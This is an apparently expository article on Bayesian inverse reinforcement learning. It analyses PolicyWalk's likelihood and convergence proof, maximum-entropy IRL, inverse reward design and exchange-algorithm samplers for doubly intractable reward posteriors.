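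In larger problems, the shortened formula gives its highest value to the wrong reward function. Raising any state's reward never lowers an optimal Q-value, so under a uniform prior the formula is highest when every state has the maximum reward, which makes every policy optimal.

Brown and Niekum restored the denominators and changed PolicyWalk in two other ways. Their reward is a weighted sum of features, and because rescaling the weights does not change the optimal policy, their proposals keep the sum of the weights' absolute values at 1. They also deleted repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations because they found that frequent pairs could unbalance the likelihood. This discards evidence if the repeats are independent choices. In the two-action example, deleting repeats would leave one of the three observations, and the probability of the best reward function would fall from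 0.363 to 0.196.

The name PolicyWalk now also refers to samplers that do not move on a grid. Bajgar and colleagues use it for a sampler that proposes rewards by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

### Why the mean reward is enough to choose a policy

PolicyWalk's main output is the posterior mean. Ramachandran and Amir justify this choice by proving the theorem mentioned earlier, that for fixed dynamics the optimal policy for the mean reward function has the lowest expected loss.

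The proof starts from the value of a fixed policy π. Write V^π(R) for the list of its values in all N states and T^π for the matrix of transition probabilities under π. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy is V^π(R) = R + γ T^π V^π(R), and solving it gives

V^π(R) = (I − γ T^π)⁻¹ R,

where I is the identity matrix. Let w(s,π) be row s of the inverse matrix. Its entries are the expected discounted numbers of visits to each state when the agent starts from s. The value in state s is then w(s,π)·R, and because the weights do not depend on R, averaging over the posterior gives

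E[V^π(s,R)] = w(s,π)·E[R].

The right-hand side is the value of π in an MDP whose reward function is the posterior mean. Let π_M be an optimal policy for that MDP. It has the highest value from every state, so its value averaged over the posterior is also the highest from every state.

The policy loss, added up over all states, is

L(R,π) = Σ_s [V∗(s,R) − V^π(s,R)].

Its posterior average is

E[L(R,π)] = Σ_s E[V∗(s,R)] − Σ_s w(s,π)·E[R].

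The first sum does not depend on π, and π_M maximises every term of the second, so π_M minimises the expected loss.

The argument doesn't depend on the expert's environment. A learner that has to act under different but known transition probabilities can plan with those probabilities and the same posterior mean reward, and still minimise its expected loss. However, the transition probabilities must be the same for every reward function under consideration. If the learner is uncertain about both the transitions and the rewards, and the two uncertainties are correlated, the average of w(s,π)·R is no longer the product of the averages.

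Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for a family of losses that combine the shortfalls in different states by a p-norm, and claim that it holds for all p. Their proof works only for p = 1, where the loss is a plain sum. For p = 2, where the loss is the square root of the sum of squares, a small counterexample shows that the claim is false. There are two states with two actions each, every action ends the episode, and reward functions A and B are equally probable:

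| State and action | Reward under A | Reward under B | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, first action | 0 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| State 1, second action | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| State 2, first action | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| State 2, second action | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The optimal policy for the mean reward takes the first action in both states. It falls short by 1 in state 1 under A and by 1 in state 2 under B, so its expected loss is 1 for either value of p. Switching to the second action in state 1 gives no shortfall under A, but under B it gives shortfalls of 1.1 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. For p = 1 the expected loss rises to 1.05, as the theorem predicts, but for p = 2 it falls to 0.74. The error has little practical effect on the 2007 results, because Ramachandran and Amir measured policy loss with p = 1.

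Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), object to the posterior mean for a different reason. The mean averages over infinitely many reward functions that disagree with the observed behaviour, so its optimal policy may disagree with that behaviour too. They prefer the reward function at the highest point of the posterior. Their example has five states in a chain, with rewards of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The expert always takes the first action. When Choi and Kim infer only the two end rewards, the optimal policy for the posterior mean takes the second action at the left end, whereas the policy for the highest point matches the expert's.

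Choi and Kim add that this happens even though they centred the prior on the true rewards. But they also restrict both rewards to lie between 0 and 1. With a standard deviation of 1, each Gaussian is nearly flat over that range, so the prior means within it are about 0.47 and 0.54, far from the true values of 0.1 and 1. At those prior means, staying at the left end is already the better choice, and the data don't move the posterior mean far enough to change that. The theorem is still correct, because it concerns the average loss over all rewards in the posterior, while the example fixes one true reward near a corner of the permitted range. The example shows that with a vague prior and few data, a learner that uses the posterior mean can contradict the expert in states where it has seen the expert act.

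### What the 2007 experiments tested

PolicyWalk was compared with Ng and Russell's algorithm on random MDPs with up to 1,000 states. Ng and Russell's algorithm uses linear programming to find a reward function that maximises the gap between the best and second-best actions. One of the two experts used Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from trial and error. The other maximised its reward over the next k steps, with k slightly below the length of the task. PolicyWalk did substantially better on both the distance between the inferred and true rewards and the policy loss.

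Policy loss is the more informative measure. Multiplying all the inferred rewards by ten changes their distance from the true rewards but leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so comparing reward distances depends partly on the scale of each method's rewards.

They also checked the posterior itself on a 16-state MDP. To build a reference distribution, they generated reward functions, simulated the expert on each, and kept those that reproduced the observed trajectory. This is a good test in principle because it uses neither the Boltzmann formula nor a Markov chain. Plots of the rewards of two arbitrarily chosen states looked very similar for the reference and for PolicyWalk's samples. But the comparison was visual and covered only two of the 16 rewards, so it could have missed errors in the relations among the others. Few generated reward functions would reproduce a long trajectory exactly,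 which is probably why they ran the check only on small problems.

The paper does not give the number of samples, the burn-in or the grid spacing, and it reports no convergence diagnostics, such as a comparison of chains from different starting points. Ramachandran and Amir prove a bound on how the number of steps grows with N under a uniform prior, but this does not show that a particular run was long enough. Each proposal changes one reward by δ, so with 1,000 states the sampler needs about 7,500 proposals on average to try changing every reward at least once. Without the run length, a reader can't tell whether the results for 1,000 states reflect the posterior or the starting point.

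### A joint prior on rewards and policies

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis published the other early design in 2011. They considered PolicyWalk's likelihood ad hoc and probably the weakest part of the method. Their model has a prior over reward functions and, for each reward function, a second prior over the policies an agent with those rewards might follow. The observed actions depend on the reward only through the policy. Their experiments used softmax policies, for which R and β determine every action probability, including its denominator. The prior over policies then reduces to a prior over β, and they chose a gamma distribution for it. The sampler infers β along with the rewards, whereas in PolicyWalk β must be set in advance.

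Their first sampler proposes a complete new reward function and a new β, drawn from the prior without regard to the current ones. The proposal probability of the new pair is then its prior probability, so the acceptance ratio is

[p(D | R′,β′) p(R′) p(β′) × p(R) p(β)] / [p(D | R,β) p(R) p(β) × p(R′) p(β′)] = p(D | R′,β′) / p(D | R,β).

The priors cancel, so the chain accepts proposals based only on the likelihood ratio. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis print this rule in an early version of the paper, but with "max" in place of "min". The listing in the June 2011 version also divides each likelihood by the prior density, which contradicts their derivation. Implementing that listing as printed would remove the prior's influence on β.

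Unlike PolicyWalk, which changes one reward slightly at each step, this sampler can jump anywhere in a single step, so it has no step size to choose and can cross between separate peaks. But the old policy is no longer a useful starting point for planning, so each proposal requires solving a full planning problem. Draws from the prior also seldom fit an informative demonstration, so the chain may reject thousands of proposals in a row. Such draws estimate the evidence badly for the same reason. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis nevertheless found 10,000 samples sufficient in tests with up to 200 states, but they judged the samplers by the quality of the resulting policies, which can be good even when the posterior is inaccurate.

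The second sampler makes better proposals by adding another unknown, the sequence of rewards that the agent received during the demonstration. It uses Gibbs sampling, which alternates between two stages. In one stage it proposes a reward function from the prior updated on the current guess at that sequence, and accepts or rejects it as before. In the other it draws a new sequence from the current reward function. In the experiments each reward was either 0 or 1, and the unknown probability of a 1 had a beta prior. This prior is conjugate, so the update has an exact formula. The drawback is a strong assumption about the distribution of the rewards.

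Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested both samplers on 100 random MDPs and 100 random mazes. Policies from the first sampler consistently lost less value than the demonstrator's policy, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. Policies from the second sampler did so less reliably. Part of this advantage comes from the setup, because the demonstrator followed exactly the softmax model that the samplers assume. A learner that always takes the best action also avoids the demonstrator's random mistakes.

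In their implementation, PolicyWalk did not improve on the demonstrator on average. They dropped the grid because it had brought no benefit, and on Ramachandran's advice they started the chain from the solution of Ng and Russell's algorithm. The chain improved only slightly on the reward function it began with, and other starting points generally gave worse results. They report checking that the chain was long enough, but the average over a converged chain does not depend on where it started, so these differences suggest that it had not converged. They blame the poor results on PolicyWalk's restrictive prior. The likelihood may also be at fault, because the acceptance ratio they give for PolicyWalk omits the softmax denominators and so favours high rewards everywhere.

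In his doctoral thesis, *Knowledge and Ignorance in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran (2011) reports the opposite, that Bayesian IRL was the best general IRL algorithm in a recent comparison. The thesis abstract doesn't name the comparison or give figures from it.

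## What if the likelihood has a normalising constant of its own?

The evidence and the transition probabilities cancel from the acceptance ratio because they do not vary with R. The denominator of the Boltzmann likelihood, a sum over the k actions in a state, does vary with R, so the sampler has to compute it for every proposal. With few actions this takes almost no time, because planning has already produced the Q-values. A likelihood for pairwise preferences has only two terms to add. But in some models of the expert, the corresponding sum or integral is too large to compute.

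### Leaving out the sum over actions

Ramachandran and Amir include this sum in their formula for a single observation but merge it with the evidence in their formula for the posterior. They also leave it out of their proof that the chain converges quickly, where they treat β Σ Q∗ as the whole log density.

In the two-action example, the shortened likelihood is exp(3 r2). The posterior changes as follows:

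| | With the sum over actions | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of r1 | −0.56 | 0 |
| Mean of r2 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Probability that action 2 is better | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Probability that the actions are equally good | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Probability of r1 = 1, r2 = 1 | 0.066 | 0.317 |

If r1 and r2 are both 1, the expert was choosing at random, yet the shortened formula gives this reward function the same probability as r1 = −1, r2 = 1. More data do not correct the error. As observations of action 2 accumulate, the correct probability that action 2 is better approaches 1, but the shortened formula's probability approaches 2/3. The mean reward is higher for action 2 under both formulas, so testing only the resulting policy would not reveal the problem here.

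The 2007 paper does not show whether its code used the shortened formula. That formula is biased towards high rewards everywhere, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's good results, so the code may well have included the sum. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, read the model as normalised separately in each state. Other papers have copied the slip, including Kusari's *CWAE-IRL* (2019), which reports that Bayesian IRL completely failed to learn the rewards on a 10-by-10 grid. Kusari does not say which likelihood his implementation used, so the shortened formula may have caused the failure.

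### Continuous actions and whole trajectories

When the expert chooses from a continuous range, such as steering angles, the sum becomes an integral, as Bajgar and colleagues note:

Z(s,R) = ∫ exp(β Q∗(s,a)) da.

If Q∗ is a downward-curving quadratic in the action, as in control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the normalising constant is a Gaussian integral with an exact formula. Otherwise, it can be approximated on a grid of actions. A grid of 100 angles is usually enough for steering, but a grid for a robot arm with seven joints and ten levels per joint requires 10^7 Q-values for each observed state, recomputed for every proposal.

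Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced, normalises over entire paths. If R(ζ) is the total reward along a path ζ and the transitions are deterministic, then

p(ζ | R) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z(R), with Z(R) = Σ_ζ exp(R(ζ)).

In the maximum-entropy model, the constant Z(R), also called the partition function, sums over every path the expert could have taken. The model's predictions can therefore differ from those of the Boltzmann model. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same turn. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third of the probability. The Boltzmann model splits the probability at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

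With 4 actions and 20 steps there are about 10^12 paths, but dynamic programming adds them up without listing them. Let Z_t(s) be the total weight of all paths of t steps from state s. Starting from Z_0(s) = 1, the recursion is

Z_{t+1}(s) = exp(R(s)) Σ_a Z_t(s′),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. On a 9-state board, 20 rounds add up only 720 terms. The result is exact when the transitions are deterministic and the number of steps is fixed.

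The normalising constant is a sum over paths, and it may be infinite if paths can be arbitrarily long. Suppose that in every state two actions keep the agent travelling, at a reward of −0.5 per step. Each extra step doubles the number of paths and multiplies the weight of each by exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, so their total weight grows by a factor of 1.21 and the sum diverges. At −1 per step, the factor is 0.74 and the sum converges. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the best-fitting weights always give a finite sum if the demonstrations end. An MCMC sampler also proposes rewards that fit less well, so its prior has to exclude those that make the sum infinite.

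The constant is harder to compute when transitions are random. The exact model averages over every possible table of outcomes, where a table fixes the next state for each action in each state, and each table has its own constant. With 9 states, 4 actions and two possible outcomes per action, there are 2^36, or about 69 billion, tables. Ziebart and colleagues assume that all tables have the same constant, and weight each path by exp(R(ζ)) times its transition probabilities. The recursion then works again, but the model treats random outcomes as if the agent partly chose them. If an action leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, the approximation gives the better outcome a probability of 0.88. Maximum causal entropy IRL avoids this by averaging over outcomes before it normalises over actions. Each state then has its own constant, which dynamic programming can compute even with random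 transitions. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) call this the most popular formulation of IRL.

Ziebart and colleagues applied their model to taxi routes in Pittsburgh, on a deterministic road network with over 300,000 states. Its predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann model. They normalised only over a class of reasonably good paths to save time, and they looked for a single best set of 22 weights. A sampler with the full constant would need a backward pass for each destination at each proposal. With about 1,850 training trips to different destinations, 10,000 steps would take about seven months if each pass took one second.

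The recursion becomes impractical in large or continuous state spaces. *ELEMENTAL* (2024), which learns rewards for robots, uses a learned policy in place of the distribution over trajectories. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) fits an approximate posterior over goals directly, because the constant is hard to estimate.

### Inverse reward design

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) infer the true reward from a reward function that a designer wrote. They treat the written reward, or proxy, as evidence about what the designer wanted in the development environment. For example, a designer who never thought of lava may write a reward that works well on grass and dirt, and the robot should not conclude from it that lava is harmless.

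Let w be the true reward weights, w̃ the proxy's weights, and φ(w̃) the average feature totals of a robot that plans with the proxy. The likelihood is

p(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ(v)) dv.

The integral runs over every proxy v that the designer might have written, and each value of φ(v) requires solving a planning problem.

Their first approximation draws a finite set of proxies, plans for each and adds up the exponentials. The feature totals do not depend on w, so the sampler can store them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) does this with sampled trajectories, and shrinks the sum further by asking the designer to choose from a short list of proxies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it also helped to include the candidate w itself among the proxies, which brings back one planning problem per proposal. (The printed formula omits the exponential from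 this extra term, apparently by mistake.)

The other approximation replaces Z(w) with the maximum-entropy constant raised to the power β. This amounts to running ordinary IRL as if the designer had given β demonstrations with feature totals φ(w̃).

They tested both approximations on grid maps with 5% lava, which was absent from the training maps. A robot that planned for the worst case among its posterior samples reliably avoided lava when the features identified the terrain directly. It did worse when a classifier had already sorted the lava into one of the familiar types. These tests measure behaviour and do not compare either approximation with the exact posterior. The robot was safer when it took the worst sample separately at each time step, since no single sample then had to penalise every dangerous terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this difference to the approximate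 inference, and it suggests that the samples covered the posterior thinly.

### What a fixed sample gets wrong

If a sampler replaces Z(R) with an estimate Ẑ(R) from a fixed set of draws, the chain converges to the posterior defined by Ẑ(R) instead of the true one, and running it longer does not correct the error. When the draws miss the few trajectories that a reward function strongly favours, Ẑ(R) tends to be too small, which gives that reward function too much probability.

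*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) gives an example in which a robot learns the angle s at which to carry a cup, from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical). The user wants either horizontal, with reward −5(s + 1), or vertical, with reward −(π/2 − s). Suppose β = 1 and the user demonstrates s = 0. The rewards at that angle are −5 and −1.57, so the probability of "horizontal" is 0.03 without the normalising constants, compared with 0.95 when they are included. Because the horizontal reward is lower at every angle, a robot that ignores the constants favours "vertical" whatever the user demonstrates.

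Estimating the constants from ten random angles works well when β is small. At β = 5, however, nearly all of the horizontal reward's integral comes from within about 0.1 radians of s = 0. The estimate is then too low about two-thirds of the time, and about half the time it is less than a third of the true value. With three independent demonstrations, the likelihood has the cube of the constant in its denominator, so an estimate at a third of the true value inflates the posterior weight by a factor of 27.

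Other researchers use the largest value of exp(βR) in place of the integral. Hoegerman and Losey argue that this approximation becomes exact as β grows, but their proof replaces the integral with a finite sum. In the continuous cup example, the true constant also depends on how steeply the reward falls from its best angle. The horizontal reward falls five times as steeply, so the ratio of the two approximate constants stays wrong by a factor of about five. The robot still reaches the right conclusion at large β because the demonstration outweighs this error.

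Drawing new samples at each step does not generally fix the problem. *Noisy Monte Carlo* (2014) studies how far such approximate chains deviate from their target. *Exact and Approximate MCMC for Doubly-intractable Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025) explains that the pseudo-marginal method, an exact alternative, needs an unbiased estimate of 1/Z. A sample average is unbiased for Z, but its reciprocal overestimates 1/Z on average.

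### The exchange algorithm

Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay (2006), in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, call a posterior doubly intractable when its likelihood contains a constant that depends on the unknown and cannot be computed. MCMC is exact only after infinitely many steps, and here even one standard step is infeasible. Their exchange algorithm avoids computing the constant by simulating data. The likelihood is f(D;R)/Z(R), where f is easy to compute and Z is the constant. One step of the algorithm goes as follows.

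1. Propose a reward function R′ from q(R→R′).

2. Draw an auxiliary data set W, of the same size and form as D, from the likelihood at R′. W is a record of what an expert with reward R′ might have done.

3. Compute

a = [f(D;R′) p(R′) q(R′→R)] / [f(D;R) p(R) q(R→R′)] × f(W;R) / f(W;R′).

4. Move to R′ with probability min(1,a), and discard W.

The step amounts to an offer to swap data sets. Before the swap, D belongs to R and W belongs to R′, and afterwards it is the other way round. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

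[f(D;R′)/Z(R′) × f(W;R)/Z(R)] / [f(D;R)/Z(R) × f(W;R′)/Z(R′)].

Z(R) and Z(R′) each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so both cancel. For a given W, the rate of moves from R to R′ is proportional to

min{f(D;R) p(R) q(R→R′) f(W;R′), f(D;R′) p(R′) q(R′→R) f(W;R)} / [Z(R) Z(R′)].

Swapping R and R′ leaves this expression unchanged. Summing over all possible W gives detailed balance, so the chain's long-run distribution is exactly the posterior.

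In the two-action example, f(D;R) = exp(3 r2), and W consists of three simulated choices. For a move from (0,1) back to (0,0), the simulated expert picks each action with probability 1/2. Let m be the number of times it picks action 2. Then a = exp(m − 3), and the acceptance probability is 1, 0.37, 0.14 or 0.05 for m = 3, 2, 1 or 0. The average is 0.32, the same as in ordinary Metropolis. For the opposite move, a is never below 1, so the sampler always accepts.

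The randomness of W generally lowers the acceptance rate. Murray and colleagues reduce this loss by passing W through a series of intermediate distributions between R′ and R. With small proposal steps, a few of these stages were enough to match the acceptance rate of a sampler given the constants. *A review on statistical inference methods for discrete Markov random fields* (2017) describes a variant that reduces the noise by averaging over several auxiliary data sets, but the simple version no longer has exactly the right long-run distribution. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo without Evaluating the Target* (Yuan and Wang, 2024) uses auxiliary data to estimate gradients that guide the proposals, and reports better performance than existing methods, though not for inference over rewards.

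### Simulating an expert for each proposal

Drawing W under the Boltzmann model means simulating an expert with reward R′, so the sampler must first solve the planning problem for R′ to get the expert's policy. If the set of actions is finite, the exchange algorithm then gains nothing, because the same Q-values give the sum over actions directly. It gains nothing for maximum-entropy IRL on a small deterministic MDP either, because the recursion used to draw paths also yields Z(R). *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses a Metropolis–Hastings sampler for rewards that still evaluates the likelihood by planning for each sample.

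The algorithm could help with continuous actions, where drawing an action can be easier than integrating over all of them. If planning gives Q∗ and its maximum over actions, the sampler can propose an action uniformly, accept it with probability exp(β(Q∗(s,a) − max Q∗)), and repeat until it accepts one. This draw is exact and needs no integral, but it becomes slow when β is large or the action has many dimensions. In inverse reward design, W would be a second proxy reward, and drawing it would probably take an inner Markov chain over proxies, with a planning problem at every step.

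Hoegerman and Losey appear to be the only ones to have applied the idea to rewards. They use double Metropolis–Hastings, which replaces the exact draw of W with a short inner chain. Their robot model is deterministic and assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, so the inner chain can avoid planning by starting from a human demonstration, perturbing it, and accepting or rejecting each change based on the trajectory's total reward. For data consisting of single state-action pairs, they would replace the trajectory reward with a Q-function, which requires planning. The method is approximate because a short inner chain does not draw exactly from the likelihood.

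The published listing also errs by drawing one auxiliary trajectory and using it for all K demonstrations, whereas the exchange algorithm requires K independent ones. The constants still cancel, but detailed balance fails. If the sampler in the two-action example drew one simulated choice and counted it three times, it would accept the move from (0,1) to (0,0) with probability 0.52 instead of 0.32, and so give too much weight to the worse reward function.

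Even so, double Metropolis–Hastings estimated the reward weights most accurately in all of Hoegerman and Losey's simulations, at both β = 5 and β = 25, and ignoring the constant was always worst. The three simulated robot tasks were pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee, each with 100 users who gave three demonstrations. The method also had the lowest error in a study with ten people who corrected a robot arm by hand, provided the model allowed each correction to depend on the previous one. In the cup example, it took 20% longer than the sampling and maximum methods for the same number of steps. The rewards had only two to four weights, and the tests measured the error of the posterior mean, so they do not show whether the spread of the posterior was right.

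## Is the chain proved to converge quickly?

Ramachandran and Amir proved that PolicyWalk converges quickly for a uniform prior whose range shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This well-known proof applies only when the data provide very little information about the rewards. For a prior with a fixed range, the same argument gives a bound that grows exponentially with the number of states.

Detailed balance guarantees that a chain converges eventually but gives no rate. The usual measure of speed is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the chain's distribution and the posterior assign any event probabilities that differ by at most ε. A chain is rapidly mixing if its mixing time grows no faster than a power of N.

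### The theorem and the lemma behind it

The theorem assumes a uniform prior over reward vectors with −Rmax ≤ R(s) ≤ Rmax for every state s. If Rmax is at most a constant times 1/N, PolicyWalk samples the posterior to within ε in O(N² log(1/ε)) steps.

The proof relies on a lemma that Ramachandran and Amir attribute to Applegate and Kannan (1991), in *Sampling and Integration of Near Log-Concave functions*. Let f be the log of the posterior density, up to an additive constant. The lemma needs two numbers, L and δ, such that for all reward functions R and R′ in the cube and every λ between 0 and 1,

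|f(R) − f(R′)| ≤ L max_s |R(s) − R′(s)|,

f(λR + (1−λ)R′) ≥ λ f(R) + (1−λ) f(R′) − δ.

L is a limit on how steep the log density is, and δ is a limit on how far it is from concave. (This δ has nothing to do with PolicyWalk's grid spacing.) If δ = 0, the density is log-concave, so it has no valley between any two points. The lemma then bounds the number of steps by

O(N² Rmax² L² e^(2δ) log(1/ε)).

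The factor N² Rmax² L² is the time a walk with small steps needs to spread over the cube. Kook and Vempala (2025) explain that the grid must be fine enough for the density to change by at most a small constant factor within each cell. This requires a spacing of about 1/L. *Log-Sobolev Inequalities and Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions* (Frieze and Kannan, 1999) proves a bound of roughly N(D/δ)² for log-concave densities, where D is the region's diameter and δ is the grid spacing. The cube's diameter is 2 Rmax √N, so this bound is also N² Rmax² L², up to a constant.

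The exponential factor accounts for possible valleys in the log density. Applegate and Kannan's proof uses conductance, which measures how easily the chain leaves the region where it is most likely to get stuck. A valley of depth δ can reduce the conductance by a factor of about e^δ, and the bound on the mixing time depends on the inverse square of the conductance.

### How the proof goes

Ramachandran and Amir take the log density to be f(R) = β Σ Q∗(s_i,a_i), summed over the observed state-action pairs. For any policy π, they define f_π(R) the same way, but with π's Q-values instead of the optimal ones. The Q-values of a fixed policy are linear in the rewards, so f_π is linear. f_π also never exceeds f, because no policy has higher Q-values than the optimal one.

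No Q-value can exceed Rmax/(1−γ) or fall below −Rmax/(1−γ). With N observations, f is therefore at most βN Rmax/(1−γ) and f_π is at least minus that amount, so f_π is never more than 2βN Rmax/(1−γ) below f. For any two reward functions,

f(λR + (1−λ)R′) ≥ f_π(λR + (1−λ)R′)

= λ f_π(R) + (1−λ) f_π(R′)

≥ λ f(R) + (1−λ) f(R′) − 2βN Rmax/(1−γ).

This is the lemma's second condition with

δ = 2βN Rmax/(1−γ).

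If Rmax = O(1/N), the N cancels and δ is bounded by a constant. Ramachandran and Amir also find that L = O(N), and the lemma then gives N² × (1/N²) × N² × e^(O(1)) × log(1/ε), which is O(N² log(1/ε)).

Their derivation of L has a gap. They divide the largest possible change in f by a distance of order 1/N, which doesn't cover pairs of points closer together than that. The result is still correct, because changing every reward by at most x changes every optimal Q-value by at most x/(1−γ), so L = βN/(1−γ) works for all pairs.

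The argument for δ uses only the total range of f. Any function that varies by at most δ over the cube is within δ of concave in the lemma's sense. The theorem therefore covers posteriors whose highest and lowest densities differ by a factor that does not grow with N.

### The size of the constant

The O notation omits the factor e^(2δ), which does not depend on N but can be enormous. With β = 1, Rmax = 1/N and γ = 0.95, δ is 2/0.05 = 40 and e^(2δ) is about 5 × 10^34. At a billion steps per second, that many steps would take more than 10^18 years.

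The proof uses the same arbitrary policy π for every pair of reward functions, but choosing π separately for each pair halves δ. If π is optimal for whichever of R and R′ has the larger weight in the average, f_π equals f there, and the shortfall comes only from the other reward function, whose weight is at most one half. This gives δ = 20 and a factor of about 2 × 10^17.

Even with this improvement, rejection sampling has a better guarantee. It draws a reward function uniformly from the cube and accepts it with probability proportional to its likelihood. Since f varies by at most 40, it accepts at least one draw in e^40 on average. That is again at most about 2 × 10^17 draws per sample, but without the extra factor of N² Rmax² L². The accepted draws are also independent and follow the posterior exactly. So under the theorem's conditions, the proof does not show that a Markov chain has any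 advantage over drawing from the prior.

### Why shrinking the rewards does not help

Ramachandran and Amir write that the limit on Rmax is "not really a restriction", because one can scale the rewards back up after computing the mean without changing the optimal policy. Scaling a known reward function does leave its optimal policy unchanged, but the scale of the rewards also affects the posterior from which the mean is computed.

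Suppose the true rewards range from −1 to 1. Dividing them by N at a fixed β has the same effect as dividing β by N. The chain then samples the posterior for an expert who is N times noisier, and multiplying the samples by N afterwards does not correct this.

In the two-action example, dividing the rewards by 10, keeping β = 1 and scaling the samples back up would give a posterior mean of 0.10 for r2 instead of the correct 0.56. The probability that action 2 is better would be 0.40, not far above its prior value of 0.33, when it should be 0.78. The better action is still the same here, but in larger problems the shrinkage can differ between states, which can change the policy.

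To recover the intended posterior, β has to be multiplied by N. The two changes then cancel, because δ depends on β and Rmax only through their product:

δ = 2(Nβ)N(1/N)/(1−γ) = 2βN/(1−γ).

The factor e^(2δ) is now e^(4βN/(1−γ)), which grows exponentially with N. The table compares the two cases for γ = 0.95 and N observations, using the original value of δ. The "greatest odds" column gives the maximum odds by which the model can favour one action over another when β = 1 and rewards are at most 1/N.

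| States | Greatest odds, rewards up to 1/N | e^(2δ), rewards up to 1/N | e^(2δ), rewards up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 to 1 | 5 × 10^34 | 10^347 |
| 100 | 1.5 to 1 | 5 × 10^34 | 10^3474 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 to 1 | 5 × 10^34 | 10^34744 |

With 1,000 states, the theorem's conditions hold only for an expert who is never more than 4% more likely to choose the best action than the worst. Typical experiments are far outside this range. Choi and Kim tested IRL methods on gridworlds with a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of up to 1 and ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. With β = 1, these settings give δ = 100,000.

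### Two further assumptions

The proof bounds a sum over observations by the number of states, N, times the largest term, which assumes that there are no more observations than states. With n observations, the formula becomes δ = 2βn Rmax/(1−γ). For 100 states, rewards of up to 1/100 and 10,000 observations, δ is 4,000 instead of 40. Collecting more data therefore weakens the guarantee, even when the rewards are tiny.

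The proof also omits the softmax denominators, but this can be fixed. With them included, the log probability of one observed action varies by at most 4βγ Rmax/(1−γ) over the cube, so δ at most doubles. L also at most doubles. The theorem's O(N² log(1/ε)) bound still holds for fixed β and γ, at most N observations and Rmax = O(1/N), but with an even larger constant.

Published discussion of the model has focused on issues other than convergence speed, such as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's objections to its likelihood. Bajgar and colleagues report a sampler that scales better than PolicyWalk in experiments, but they do not list a bound on its mixing time among their contributions.

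### When is a reward posterior log-concave?

If the posterior were log-concave, δ would be zero and the exponential factor would disappear. Reward posteriors generally are not log-concave because of the maximisation in the Bellman equation. It makes each optimal Q-value a maximum of linear functions of the rewards. Such a maximum is convex, because the best policy for an average of two reward functions cannot do better on either one than the best policy for that one. Choi and Kim state this convexity as a theorem.

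The shortened formula in the 2007 proof is a sum of such Q-values, so its log density is convex, the opposite of what the lemma needs. In the full formula, the log probability of an observed action is

β Q∗(s,a) − ln Σ_a′ exp(β Q∗(s,a′)).

The first term is convex and the second, with its minus sign, is concave. Their sum can be either, or neither.

A small example shows how separate peaks arise. An expert can stop and receive 0, or continue to a junction and choose between two rewards, r1 and r2. The recording ends at the junction, so the second choice is unknown. Ignoring discounting and taking β = 1, the probability that the expert continues is sigmoid(max(r1,r2)). The likelihood of the expert continuing three times is 0.39 at r1 = 1, r2 = −1 and also at r1 = −1, r2 = 1, but only 0.125 halfway between, where both rewards are 0.

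With independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior has peaks at (0.88, 0) and (0, 0.88). The data show that something beyond the junction is probably worth having, but not which reward it is. More data of the same kind deepen the valley between the peaks. Along the highest path between them, the density drops only to 79% of its peak value after three observations, but to 10% after 30.

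Each region of reward functions that share an optimal policy, however, is convex, because linear inequalities define it. Within a region, all the optimal Q-values are linear and the log-likelihood is concave. With a log-concave prior, such as a uniform, Gaussian or Laplace one, the posterior is made up of log-concave pieces, and valleys can occur only where a path crosses from one piece to another. One piece contains nearly all the probability if the data leave almost no doubt about the optimal policy, but the probability may be spread over many pieces if the demonstrations miss many states.

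Some reward posteriors are log-concave everywhere. This holds in one-step problems such as the two-action example, where there is no later choice to maximise over and the Q-values are the rewards. It also holds for the maximum-entropy model with deterministic transitions if the data are complete paths. The log probability of a path is then its total reward, which is linear in R, minus ln Z(R), which is convex.

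The two-action example also shows how much the proof's method can overstate the difficulty. The log-likelihood varies by 6 between the best and worst reward functions, so using only its range would give δ = 6 and multiply the bound by e^12, or about 160,000, even though the true δ is zero. A huge upper bound is therefore not evidence that the chain is slow.

### What general theory promises

For log-concave targets, the number of steps grows only polynomially with the dimension. *The Geometry of Logconcave Functions and an O∗ (n3) Sampling Algorithm* (Lovasz and Vempala, 2003) gives a random walk that needs about n⁴ steps for one sample in n dimensions, or n³ per sample when many are needed, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the error. The result does not assume local smoothness, so it would also cover a reward posterior restricted to a single optimal policy.

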